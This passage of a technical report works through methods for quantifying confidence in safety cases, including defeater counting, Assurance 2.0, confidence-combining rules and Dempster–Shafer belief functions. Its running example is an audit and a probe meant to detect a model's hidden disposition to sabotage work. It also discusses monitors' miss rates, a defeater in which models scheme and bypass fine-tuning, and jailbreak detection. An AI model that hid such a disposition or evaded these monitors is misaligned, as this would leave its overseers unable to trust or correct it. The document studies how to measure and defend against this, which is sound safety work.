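But the method doesn't define how strong a score of 4/8 is. Every defeater counts equally, however likely or important it is, and Goodenough and colleagues leave weighting for later work. The score also depends on how the engineers divide up the argument. The program has four blocks but only two paths through it, so the same test eliminates three of four rebutting defeaters if they argue block by block, and one of two if they argue path by path. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different arguments.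 If 15,000 successful tests eliminate a defeater, another 15,000 don't change the score.

The scoring method also handles shared errors poorly. Suppose an audit and a probe have four defeaters each, and the evaluators have eliminated three of each. If the two remaining defeaters are different, the combined score is 6/8. If both are "the model recognises the test", the rule for combining scores counts this defeater once, which gives 6/7. The second score is higher, even though a single fact about the model could undermine both results. The list of defeaters is still useful, because it shows that the same doubt applies to both tests.

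### Assurance 2.0

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, developers also use defeaters, but they do so after checking the argument's logic and before calculating any probabilities. The aim is "indefeasible justification", which means that the developers have considered objections so thoroughly that they expect no credible doubt to change the decision.

The first check is logical and tests whether each step in the argument is deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the claims beneath it are. The claims beneath it include subclaims, which support the parent directly, and a side claim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. Evidence usually supports a measured claim, which records what the test found, and engineers then argue from this to a useful claim about the system.

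In the probe example, the measured claim is that every transcript scored below the threshold, and the useful claim is that the model has no hidden disposition to sabotage work. To deduce the second from the first, the developer would need a side claim such as "this procedure flags every model that has the disposition". That side claim is false, because the probe has a 20% miss rate. The developer could instead make a weaker claim that includes a probability, such as that the model has at most a 3% chance of having the disposition. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such claims, but the argument must then justify the 10% prior as well as the probe's error rates.

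The developers then look for defeaters. Until they resolve a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. They can resolve a defeater by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, or accepting it as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also limit how many minor doubts a case may contain. They suggest that 10 unresolved warnings from an automated code check might be acceptable, but 100 would not.

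Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. In Goodenough and colleagues' count, it can raise the score, since identifying and eliminating one more defeater turns 3/4 into 4/5. In probability terms, the answer depends on whether the assessors' earlier figure already allowed for such doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only when the argument is logically sound. They use the probabilities to compare arguments, find weak steps and decide how much effort a less critical system needs. Checking the logic first is also their reply to a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who found that many earlier methods produced implausible results.

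Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a calculation that shows why the remaining doubt matters. If $P$ is the probability that the safety argument is correct, the overall risk is

$$R=P\,R_{\text{ok}}+(1-P)\,R_{\neg\text{ok}}$$

where $R_{\text{ok}}$ is the risk if the argument is correct and $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ is the risk without it. Suppose these are one in a million and one in a thousand, and the assessors are 95% confident in the argument. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

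### Rules for combining confidence

Assessors need a rule for deriving confidence in a parent claim from confidence in its subclaims. In a December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven such rules on the same example, in which three subclaims have confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. In the table, $c$ is the confidence in a subclaim and $d=1-c$ is the doubt.

| Rule | Formula | When it applies | Result |
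|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | $\max(0,\,1-d_1-d_2-d_3)$ | The parent needs every subclaim; any dependence | 0.55 |
| Product | $c_1c_2c_3$ | The parent needs every subclaim; they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | $c_1\,P(c_2\mid c_1)\,P(c_3\mid c_1,c_2)$ | Each subclaim builds on the ones before; assessors estimate the dependence | 0.761 |
| Arithmetic mean | $(c_1+c_2+c_3)/3$ | The subclaims cover separate, equally important parts of the parent | 0.85 |
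| Weighted average | $w_1c_1+w_2c_2+w_3c_3$ | The subclaims cover separate parts of unequal importance | 0.865 |
| Maximum | $\max(c_1,c_2,c_3)$ | Each subclaim supports the whole parent; the weaker ones add nothing | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | $1-d_1d_2d_3$ | Each subclaim supports the whole parent; the doubts are independent | 0.997 |

The chain uses 0.89 and 0.95 for the two conditional probabilities. The weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the sum printed in the report swaps the last two confidence values and actually gives 0.86. In both averages, each confidence value is relative to its own part of the parent claim.

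The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so doubt about the parent claim ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. Dependence between the subclaims explains only some of this range. Whatever the dependence, confidence in the parent claim must be between 0.55 and 0.80 if it needs all three subclaims, and between 0.90 and 1 if any one of them is enough. The assessors therefore have to settle how the subclaims support the parent before they consider how the subclaims depend on each other.

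Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the sum-of-doubts and product rules, but now recommend them only for special cases. Both rules give low confidence for any large argument. With 20 subclaims at 99% confidence each, for example, they give 80% and 82%, even if the developer added most of the subclaims to be thorough.

Their new method starts from the ways in which the parent claim could be false, which they call concerns. Each subclaim eliminates some of them. Confidence from two subclaims $A$ and $B$ is the total share they eliminate, counting any overlap once:

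$$c_{\text{parent}}=c_A+c_B-c_{A\cap B}$$

If the subclaims eliminate concerns independently, the overlap is $c_Ac_B$ and the formula becomes the product of doubts. If one subclaim eliminates only concerns that the other also eliminates, the formula becomes the maximum. If the two don't overlap, their contributions add, which leads to the weighted average when each subclaim covers its own part. For example, suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. Overall confidence is then 90.5%, before allowing for doubt about how the assessors divided the risk.

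In the running example, the audit and the probe both support the whole claim that the model has no hidden disposition, but multiplying the doubts that remain after each gives far too low a figure. The doubt is 3.4% after the clean audit alone and 2.4% after the clean probe alone. Their product is 0.08%, but Bayes' rule gives 0.77% even if the tests are conditionally independent, and 1.5% with the shared misses described earlier. The product is too low because both doubts already include the 10% prior, so multiplying them counts the prior twice. Confidence values in Bloomfield and Rushby's method also include the prior, so this mistake is easy to make with the method whenever two pieces of evidence support the same claim. Multiplying would be appropriate if each doubt were instead the chance that one line of argument, on its own, fails to establish the claim.

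The maximum rule isn't always safe either. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it as a conservative estimate when assessors can't justify independence. In the running example it gives 97.6%, which is below the correct figure. But in Littlewood and Wright's surprising case it would have given 99.96%, although the two lines of evidence together justified only 96.7%.

### The side claim that subclaims are independent

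Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the product of doubts with a claim that some software contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% are independent, their product is 0.5%, so the two methods together give 99.5% confidence.

This calculation relies on a side claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough to justify it. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the assessors' confidence in the side claim. If that confidence is 90%, the overall confidence drops from 99.5% to 89.5%.

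This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so a developer could raise the score by deleting the static analysis and, with it, the need for independence. The score is lower because multiplication gives the parent claim no credit when the side claim is false. But assessors would still have the test results if the two methods shared errors. If they fall back on 95% in that case, they would calculate 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The right figure depends on what else they would learn if the side claim proved false. If the methods share errors because both rely on the same wrong description of the code, even 95% may be too high.

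Bloomfield and Rushby note that assuming independence can cause a larger error when confidence is low. If two subclaims each have 49% confidence, multiplying their doubts gives an overall doubt of 26%, or 74% confidence, but the true confidence could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. For subclaims at 95% and 90%, the range is only 95% to 100%. For severe harms, though, the ratio of worst-case doubt to calculated doubt may matter more. Worst-case doubt is about twice the calculated doubt in the first example (51% against 26%) but ten times the calculated doubt in the second (5% against 0.5%).

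Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) avoid these numbers in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* by classifying each claim as true, false or uncertain. To call a claim true or false, assessors need consistent and representative evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trusted source and a sound method, or else a good reason to treat the claim as an assumption. If the side claim is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however strong the subclaims are.

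Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs about as well as experts do. This would show that the tool matches a physical inspection (the top claim) only if experts do as well with photographs as on site (the side claim). Since experts might find more cracks on site, the top claim stays uncertain. Hafver and colleagues mention a numerical version, which gives the top claim a 50% probability when the side claim fails, but they warn that this would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested their method on real cases. The method would stop a developer from claiming 99.5% based on an unexamined assumption, but it also treats small and serious doubts alike.

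For an audit and a probe, evaluators could support the side claim by measuring how often both tests miss the same model organisms. This would take about 75 models. Without them, evaluators would mostly have to argue from how the tests work, for example by showing that the developers built the two tests with different labels and models.

### A safety case for cyber misuse

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template for an AI safety case. The top claim is that releasing the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One branch concerns novel cyberattacks, which developers can't test for in advance because nobody knows what they would look like. The argument therefore relies on the claims that the developer would take the system offline within seven days and that an attack would cause less than $1 billion of damage in that time.

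Three subclaims support the seven-day limit:

- **Detection:** monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- **Revision:** the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- **Removal:** the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

A side claim is that these activities follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues also attach defeaters: monitoring might miss an attack because attackers try to avoid detection, and a company under pressure might not follow an emergency protocol that worked in a drill.

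The doubt about monitoring is hard to assess even qualitatively. To accept it as a residual doubt, assessors have to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do, but the developers chose monitoring because they could not foresee such attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that society could withstand an attack that the monitors missed.

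To estimate probabilities, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned to 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The instances answered for up to five rounds, but stopped early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers varied less between rounds.

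Barrett and colleagues first tried this on 100 questions with known outcomes that the forecasting site Metaculus had posted after the model's knowledge cutoff. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts, meaning they matched the frequency of outcomes more closely. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the safety case was to hold up under investigation. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning.

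Over ten repetitions, these estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of consistency, but 50 instances of one model can consistently make the same mistake, as the judges in Zhang and Martinez's study tended to do. Giving the instances different roles may add some variety, but showing every instance the group's answers probably reduces it, and the weighting favours instances that don't change their answers.

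The panel's estimates do not enter the calculation of confidence in the seven-day limit. For that, Barrett and colleagues assumed values for the sake of illustration:

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side claim (implied) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The doubts about the three subclaims are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of 0. Multiplying the three confidence values gives 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues get about 20% because they also include the side claim about delays. They write that the sum of doubts assumes independence, but it gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the subclaims depend on each other. The overall doubt equals the sum only when no two subclaims can fail together.

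Bloomfield and Rushby later reanalysed the example with their new rules. They rejected the product of doubts and the weighted average because the system goes offline in time only if all three activities succeed in order. The conditional chain is the right rule, and they argued that the subclaims already have the conditional form it needs. For example, the five days for revision begin when monitoring detects an attack. They concluded that 21.8% is exact for these inputs.

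That conclusion needs one more condition. The wording of the subclaims accounts for the order of events, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget, staff and research may support all three activities. Suppose the developer is equally likely to have a strong team or a weak one. A strong team achieves detection, revision and removal with probabilities of 80%, 95% and 80%, and a weak one with probabilities of 16%, 67% and 32%. The averages are still 48%, 81% and 56%, but the probability that all three succeed is 32%. If assessors know only the averages, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 48%. The product is exact only if they estimated each figure on the assumption that the earlier activities had succeeded, and took into account what that success reveals about the team.

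Barrett and colleagues also asked what 95% confidence in the seven-day limit would require. The calculation has seven inputs, three for evidence and four for side claims. If all seven are equal, each must be about 99.3% under either rule. The rules agree because small, independent doubts rarely coincide, so adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the confidence values. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify 99.3% for claims about the future, such as whether executives would take a product offline despite the cost. The full safety case would require even higher figures.

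They conclude that confidence is very difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case by making developers examine its weak points. They recommend assessing confidence with methods like Assurance 2.0, but leave open whether any practical method could justify the confidence needed when harms could be catastrophic. They think several diverse arguments for the same claim might help, though developers would then have to show that those arguments do not share errors.

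## Belief functions and Dempster's rule

A confidence of 50% can mean that the evidence for and against a claim is evenly balanced, or that there is hardly any evidence. Belief functions can distinguish these cases, unlike a single probability, because they let an assessor leave part of the support uncommitted. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in 1976, so the approach is usually called Dempster–Shafer theory.

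### Mass, belief and plausibility

An assessor starts with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. This list is called the frame of discernment, written $\Omega$. In the running example, its entries are "safe" (no hidden disposition) and "unsafe". The assessor then divides a total mass of 1 among the subsets of $\Omega$. Mass on {safe} supports that answer, while mass on {safe, unsafe} is uncommitted because the evidence behind it doesn't favour either answer.

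The belief in a set of answers $A$ is the mass that supports it outright, and the plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it:

$$\text{bel}(A)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq B\subseteq A}m(B),\qquad \text{pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset}m(B)$$

Suppose a clean audit puts a mass of 0.6 on "safe" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. "Safe" then has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, while "unsafe" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4.

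With three or more possible answers, an assessor can assign mass to some of them as a group. If the answers are "safe", "clumsy" and "saboteur", an assessor who sees a destructive act in a test might put 0.8 on {clumsy, saboteur} without having to say how much of it belongs to each.

Someone who has to act on the result still needs a probability. The usual method, described by Denœux (2007) in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, divides the mass on each set equally among its members. An assessor with no evidence then gives "safe" a probability of 1/2 if the list of possible answers has two entries but 1/3 if it has three, so this probability depends partly on how the assessor wrote the list.

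### Combining two findings

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions by multiplying every mass in one by every mass in the other. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict, $K$. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1:

$$m_{12}(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset}m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

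Suppose the audit supports "safe" at 0.6 and the probe supports it at 0.7, with the rest uncommitted. Under Dempster's rule, the combined uncommitted portion is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the combined support for "safe" is 0.88.

Now suppose that the probe supports "unsafe" at 0.7 instead:

| | Probe: unsafe (0.7) | Probe: uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: safe (0.6) | Conflict, 0.42 | Safe, 0.18 |
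| Audit: uncommitted (0.4) | Unsafe, 0.28 | Uncommitted, 0.12 |

Dividing the three remaining products by 0.58 gives 0.31 for "safe", 0.48 for "unsafe" and 0.21 uncommitted.

Under Dempster's rule, having no evidence also leads to different results from assigning a probability of 50% to each answer. If an assessor with no evidence adds the clean audit, the result is the audit's masses, 0.6 for "safe" and 0.4 uncommitted. If the assessor instead starts with a mass of 0.5 on each answer, the same audit gives 0.71 for "safe" and 0.29 for "unsafe", with nothing uncommitted.

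The masses of 0.6 and 0.7 are illustrative and do not come from the error rates in the running example, but they can be compared with them. If the prior is an ordinary probability, a support of $s$ for "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by $1/(1-s)$. A support of 0.6 is therefore equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 2.5 to 1. In the running example, the clean audit's ratio of 3.17 corresponds to a support of 0.68, and the clean probe's ratio of 4.5 corresponds to 0.78. Dempster's rule combines the two supports into 0.93, which is equivalent to 14.25 to 1, the ratio for independent tests. With the shared misses described earlier, the ratio was 7.1 to 1, which corresponds to a support of only 0.86.

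### Evidence that overlaps

Dempster's rule requires the sources to be distinct, which Denœux explains as meaning that no elementary item of evidence may be counted twice. Two experts whose opinions rest partly on the same experiences are therefore not distinct sources. Denœux also notes that Dempster found the real-world meaning of independence hard to describe.

For example, suppose that the audit and the probe both rely on one study of model organisms, which by itself supports "safe" at 0.5. The audit also has separate evidence with support 0.2, and the probe has separate evidence with support 0.4. Combining each with the study gives the supports above, 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for the audit and 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 for the probe. Counting each of the three items once gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.76. Applying Dempster's rule to 0.6 and 0.7 gives 0.88 because it counts the study twice.

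Assessors often know that sources overlap but can't describe how. Denœux's cautious rule is meant for this situation. He writes a mass function that supports only $A$ as $A^w$, where $w$ is the uncommitted mass. The audit is then $\text{safe}^{0.4}$ and the probe $\text{safe}^{0.3}$. Dempster's rule multiplies the exponents, but the cautious rule takes the smaller one:

$$\text{Dempster: } \text{safe}^{0.4\times0.3}=\text{safe}^{0.12},\qquad \text{cautious: } \text{safe}^{\min(0.4,\,0.3)}=\text{safe}^{0.3}$$

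The cautious rule therefore gives a support of 0.7 instead of 0.88. If an assessor enters the same audit five times, the support stays at 0.6, while Dempster's rule raises it to 0.99. In the example with the shared study, 0.7 is a little too low because the rule also leaves out the audit's separate evidence.

When neither finding supports "unsafe", the two rules use the same arithmetic as the product-of-doubts and maximum rules for assurance cases. The product is easier to justify here than in assurance cases, because an uncommitted mass of 0.4 is not a 40% probability that the model is unsafe and contains no prior that multiplication would count twice.

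Most mass functions support several sets at once. Denœux breaks each one into pieces of the form $A^w$ and takes the smaller exponent for every set. He justifies this by the principle of least commitment, under which an assessor chooses the least informative result that is at least as informative as each source. But some mass functions have pieces with exponents above 1, which represent reasons not to believe something, and the rule can then be less cautious than Dempster's. In one of his examples, two sources each divide most of their mass between two pairs of answers, and all four pairs contain the answer $b$. Dempster's rule gives $b$ a belief of 0.64, and the cautious rule gives it 0.80.

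The cautious rule also gives the same result as Dempster's rule when the audit supports only "safe" and the probe supports only "unsafe", because the two findings have no piece in common and taking the minimum therefore has no effect.

*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* lets the analyst choose how the masses of the two sources occur together, with Dempster's rule as one special case. Trying every possible choice shows how much the result depends on assuming independence. For the two agreeing findings, combined support for "safe" ranges from 0.7 to 1. For the conflicting findings, belief in "unsafe" ranges from 0.25 to 0.57, and belief in "safe" from 0 to 0.43.

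The choice of rule also depends on whether the sources are reliable. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) sorts four rules as follows:

| | All sources reliable | At least one source reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sources | Conjunctive rule (Dempster's rule without the rescaling) | Disjunctive rule |
| Overlapping sources | Cautious rule | Bold rule |

The disjunctive rule assigns each product to the union of the two sets, so it supports "safe" only to the extent that both sources do. For the two agreeing findings, that support is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) also recommends averaging the masses of dependent sources, which here gives 0.65, less than the 0.7 from the probe alone.

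### Discounting a source

An assessor who only partly trusts a source can discount it, which moves some of its mass to $\Omega$. A discount rate of $\alpha$ multiplies every mass by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha$ to the uncommitted mass. Suppose the probe supports "unsafe" at 0.7, but the assessor considers it only 50% reliable. Its support falls to 0.35, and combining it with the audit gives 0.49 for "safe", 0.18 for "unsafe" and 0.33 uncommitted, whereas "unsafe" had the greater support before discounting.

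Discounting each source separately assumes that they are unreliable for unrelated reasons. If the audit and the probe both support "safe" and each is 50% reliable, their supports fall from 0.60 and 0.70 to 0.30 and 0.35, which combine to 0.55. But one faulty judge model might have scored the audit and labelled the probe's training data, in which case either both tests are reliable or neither is. The evaluators should then combine the original supports, which gives 0.88, before discounting the result to 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44.

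### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1984, Lotfi Zadeh published an example that people still cite against Dempster's rule. One doctor thinks a patient has a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another thinks the patient has a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and rescales, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

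*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues from a similar example that the rule cannot manage conflict between sources. Critics have proposed other ways to treat the conflicting mass. Yager's rule adds it to the uncommitted mass. Proportional conflict redistribution, which *DSmT* applies to Zadeh's example, returns each piece of conflict to the answers that produced it, in proportion to their masses. In the example with the audit and the probe, "safe" gets back 0.42 × 0.6/1.3 = 0.19 and "unsafe" gets back 0.23. The rules give these results:

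| | Safe | Unsafe | Uncommitted | Belief in a tumour in Zadeh's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Yager | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.0001 |
| Proportional redistribution (PCR5) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |

Denœux notes that the alternatives are generally not associative, so the result can depend on the order in which an assessor combines the findings. Suppose a reasoning monitor supports "safe" at 0.5. Under Yager's rule, combining the audit with the probe and then adding the monitor gives a belief in "safe" of 0.45, but combining the audit with the monitor and then adding the probe gives 0.24.

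Defenders of Dempster's rule attribute the surprising result to how Zadeh modelled the situation. R package dst's *Zadeh Example*, a worked tutorial, credits this defence to Haenni, who made it in 2005. Each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, so the rule excludes both diagnoses and leaves the tumour as certain. Bayes' rule would give the same result. The tutorial instead treats each doctor as choosing from a separate list and assumes that the patient has what at least one of them diagnosed. Dempster's rule then gives "meningitis or concussion" a belief of 0.98 and the tumour a plausibility of 0.02.

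A small discount also removes the paradox. If each doctor has a 1% chance of being unreliable, the rule gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and 0.015 to a tumour.

This defence seems right about the doctors, but it relies on the assessor noticing the problem, and rescaling makes it harder to notice. Suppose the audit supports "safe" at 0.95 and the probe supports "unsafe" at 0.95. One of the tests has probably gone badly wrong, but Dempster's rule gives 0.49 to each conclusion and leaves only 0.03 uncommitted, which looks like evenly balanced evidence. Reporting the conflict of 0.90 alongside the result would make the problem clear. Denœux mentions an approach in which assessors who find a large conflict look for its cause and revise their assumptions.

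### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic expresses the same three quantities for a yes-or-no claim as an "opinion". It consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which sum to 1, together with a base rate $a$, the probability the claim would have without specific evidence. The probability for making decisions is

$$E=b+a\,u$$

Its combination rules are similar in purpose to those above but use different formulas. After the conflicting audit and probe, the opinion about "safe" has $b$ = 0.31, $d$ = 0.48 and $u$ = 0.21. With the running example's base rate of 90%, the probability of safety is 50%.

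Unlike a prior in Bayes' rule, the base rate fills in only the uncommitted part, so it hardly matters when the evidence leaves little uncommitted. If the evaluators instead treated the 90% as a third source and combined it with the two findings by Dempster's rule, the probability of safety would be 87%. They therefore have to decide whether the prior is evidence or a default for when evidence is lacking.

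### Confidence in assurance cases

Several groups have used belief functions to carry confidence from the evidence in an assurance case up to its top claim. Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) do this in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, partly to counter confirmation bias. They cite the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft, whose writers and reviewers assumed the aircraft was safe because of its past success and missed the design flaws that led to the loss of one. Their method requires reviewers to judge how far each piece of evidence is sufficient for its purpose and how far it is insufficient. Any remaining mass is uncertain, so a reviewer who assigns 0.5 to sufficient and 0.2 to insufficient leaves 0.3 as uncertain.

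The reviewers assess only the evidence, and a program uses their assessments to work up through the claims. Its formula depends on how the supporting claims relate to the claim they support. Ayoub and colleagues illustrate this with ten safety requirements. If engineers both formally verify and test the system against all ten, the two arguments are alternatives, and the program combines them with Dempster's rule. If engineers formally verify the system against three requirements and test it against the other seven, the arguments are disjoint, and the program takes an average with weights of 3 and 7.

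The same method could assess a claim that a model will not sabotage work. Suppose that 70% of its use is coding, where evaluators have both an audit and a probe, and 30% is research, where they have only an audit. With invented masses, the calculation is:

| | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit on coding | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probe on coding | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
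| Coding overall, by Dempster's rule | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Audit on research | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Top claim, weighted 70 to 30 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

In the third row, the conflict is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.19, and the products that support "sufficient" add up to 0.66. Dividing 0.66 by 1 − 0.19 gives 0.81. Using the cautious rule for the audit and the probe would reduce this result to 0.68 and the figure for the top claim from 0.69 to 0.59. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that Dempster's rule assumes independent supporting claims, but the method has no step for testing that assumption.

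Cyra and Górski had earlier proposed a method in which reviewers choose from a verbal scale. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the scale as having 24 points, each combining a decision about a claim with a level of confidence in that decision. The method converts the reviewers' choices into belief and plausibility and has a different rule for each of four kinds of argument. For alternative arguments it uses Yager's rule, so conflict between an audit and a probe would appear as uncertainty in the result.

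Guiochet, Wang and colleagues at LAAS, a French research laboratory, have developed a series of such methods. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* defines confidence with belief functions but uses Bayesian networks to propagate it. *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* explains that the later work represents trust as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, with rules that distinguish complementary premises from redundant ones. *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* derives rules for any number of premises and checks them with a sensitivity analysis.

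All of these methods need numbers from experts. *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* estimates its parameters from a survey of safety experts. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions* objects that such numbers are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and proposes a version of the theory without them. Hafver and colleagues add that a number does not show how someone assigned it, and that propagating numbers loses this information. An uncommitted mass of 0.3 shows that an expert was unsure, but not why, or whether another expert was unsure for the same reason.

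### Checking the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that belief functions are a plausible way to judge a single piece of evidence, but they object to using them throughout an argument. In their view, this means trying to assess all at once whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives objections, and how strong it is. Assurance 2.0 settles the first two questions before calculating any confidence.

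If the audit on research tasks in the worked example had given 0 for sufficient, 0.9 for insufficient and 0.1 for uncertain, the top claim would still get 0.57 for sufficient and only 0.35 for insufficient. This is because the good results on coding would outweigh the bad ones in the average. Under Assurance 2.0, developers would stop and deal with the research tasks, since the claim that the model is safe in both settings is false if it is unsafe in one.

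*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* comes closest to answering this objection. Its method writes the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions, then uses Dempster–Shafer theory to quantify the uncertainty of each expression and derive a formula for the conclusion. For example, suppose two premises have supports of 0.8 and 0.9, and every expression linking premises to the conclusion has a support of 0.9. If the conclusion needs both premises, its support is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. If either premise is enough, the two routes have supports of 0.72 and 0.81, which combine to about 0.95. The assessor therefore has to state the logic before calculating, and a reviewer can dispute it separately from the numbers.

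This answers only part of the objection. The calculation still runs if an expression has weak support, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would require the developers to repair the argument first. Both figures also depend on the assumption that the sources are distinct.

### Uses on AI systems in 2026

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies belief functions inside vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Before such a model produces each token (a word or part of a word), its last layer turns a list of internal features into a score for every candidate token. Huang and colleagues treat each feature as evidence for or against each candidate. A piece of evidence with weight $e$ gives a support of $1-\exp(-e)$, so Dempster's rule simply adds the weights of evidence supporting the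 same conclusion. The supports of 0.6 and 0.7 above have weights of 0.92 and 1.20, and their sum, 2.12, corresponds to a support of 0.88.

They then calculate two measures. Conflict is high when strong evidence for a candidate meets strong evidence against it, and ignorance is high when the evidence leaves much of the mass uncommitted. They tested both on four open-weight models and compared them with five existing methods. The AUC for distinguishing bad answers from good ones, averaged over the models, was:

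| Type of failure | Conflict | Ignorance | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 76.1% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Jailbreak | 75.7% | 66.5% | 75.2% |
| Deliberately altered images | 83.6% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of images | 89.4% | 94.8% | 69.4% |
| All four | 81.2% | 78.3% | 70.7% |

The overall gain is 10.5 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues call a relative improvement. It comes mostly from altered and unfamiliar images. On jailbreaks, which matter most for misuse, the gain is half a percentage point. On one model, conflict scored 53.5% on jailbreaks, while an existing method reached 84.2%. Huang and colleagues' method adds less than 5 milliseconds per example but needs access to the model's internals.

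These results are about individual answers. A model that knows the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one may show little conflict or ignorance, and the tests did not include such a model. The results also do not show that the features are distinct sources, since one network computes them all from the same input. If the features overlap, the masses could be far too large while AUC barely changes, because AUC measures only how the answers are ranked. Evaluators could use conflict as a score to flag transcripts, but they would have to measure its miss and false-alarm rates before treating it as evidence about a model.

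Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, use belief functions to compare how far people trust a chatbot with how trustworthy it is. Their system combines evidence about the chatbot by proportional redistribution, represents the user's trust as an opinion in subjective logic, and issues a warning when trust and trustworthiness differ too much. They recorded 144 steps in 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. When a user trusts the chatbot too much, the system's policy is to prompt the chatbot for an explanation. Ding and colleagues conclude that this policy doesn't match what worked in the sessions, where corrections narrowed the gap in all six observed cases of excessive trust.

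The evidence about the chatbot came from an observer, who marked each event as positive or negative and rated its severity. The system then assigned masses using constants the designers had chosen. For example, a positive event started with 0.7 for trustworthy, 0.1 for untrustworthy and 0.2 uncommitted. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these masses record the observer's judgement of an event and do not measure the quality of the chatbot's output. A narrower gap therefore means the user's estimated trust moved closer to a score based on those judgements, and both could be wrong about whether the chatbot was safe to rely on.

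## Weight-of-evidence reviews by structured judgement

Regulators of food and chemicals have to combine animal experiments, laboratory studies, computer models and studies of human populations, often without an error rate for any of them. One common method is a weight-of-evidence review, in which experts judge each body of evidence and explain how they reached a conclusion from all of it. They can state the conclusion in numbers or in words. (Good's log-likelihood measure has the same name but is a formula.)

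### The European Food Safety Authority's three steps

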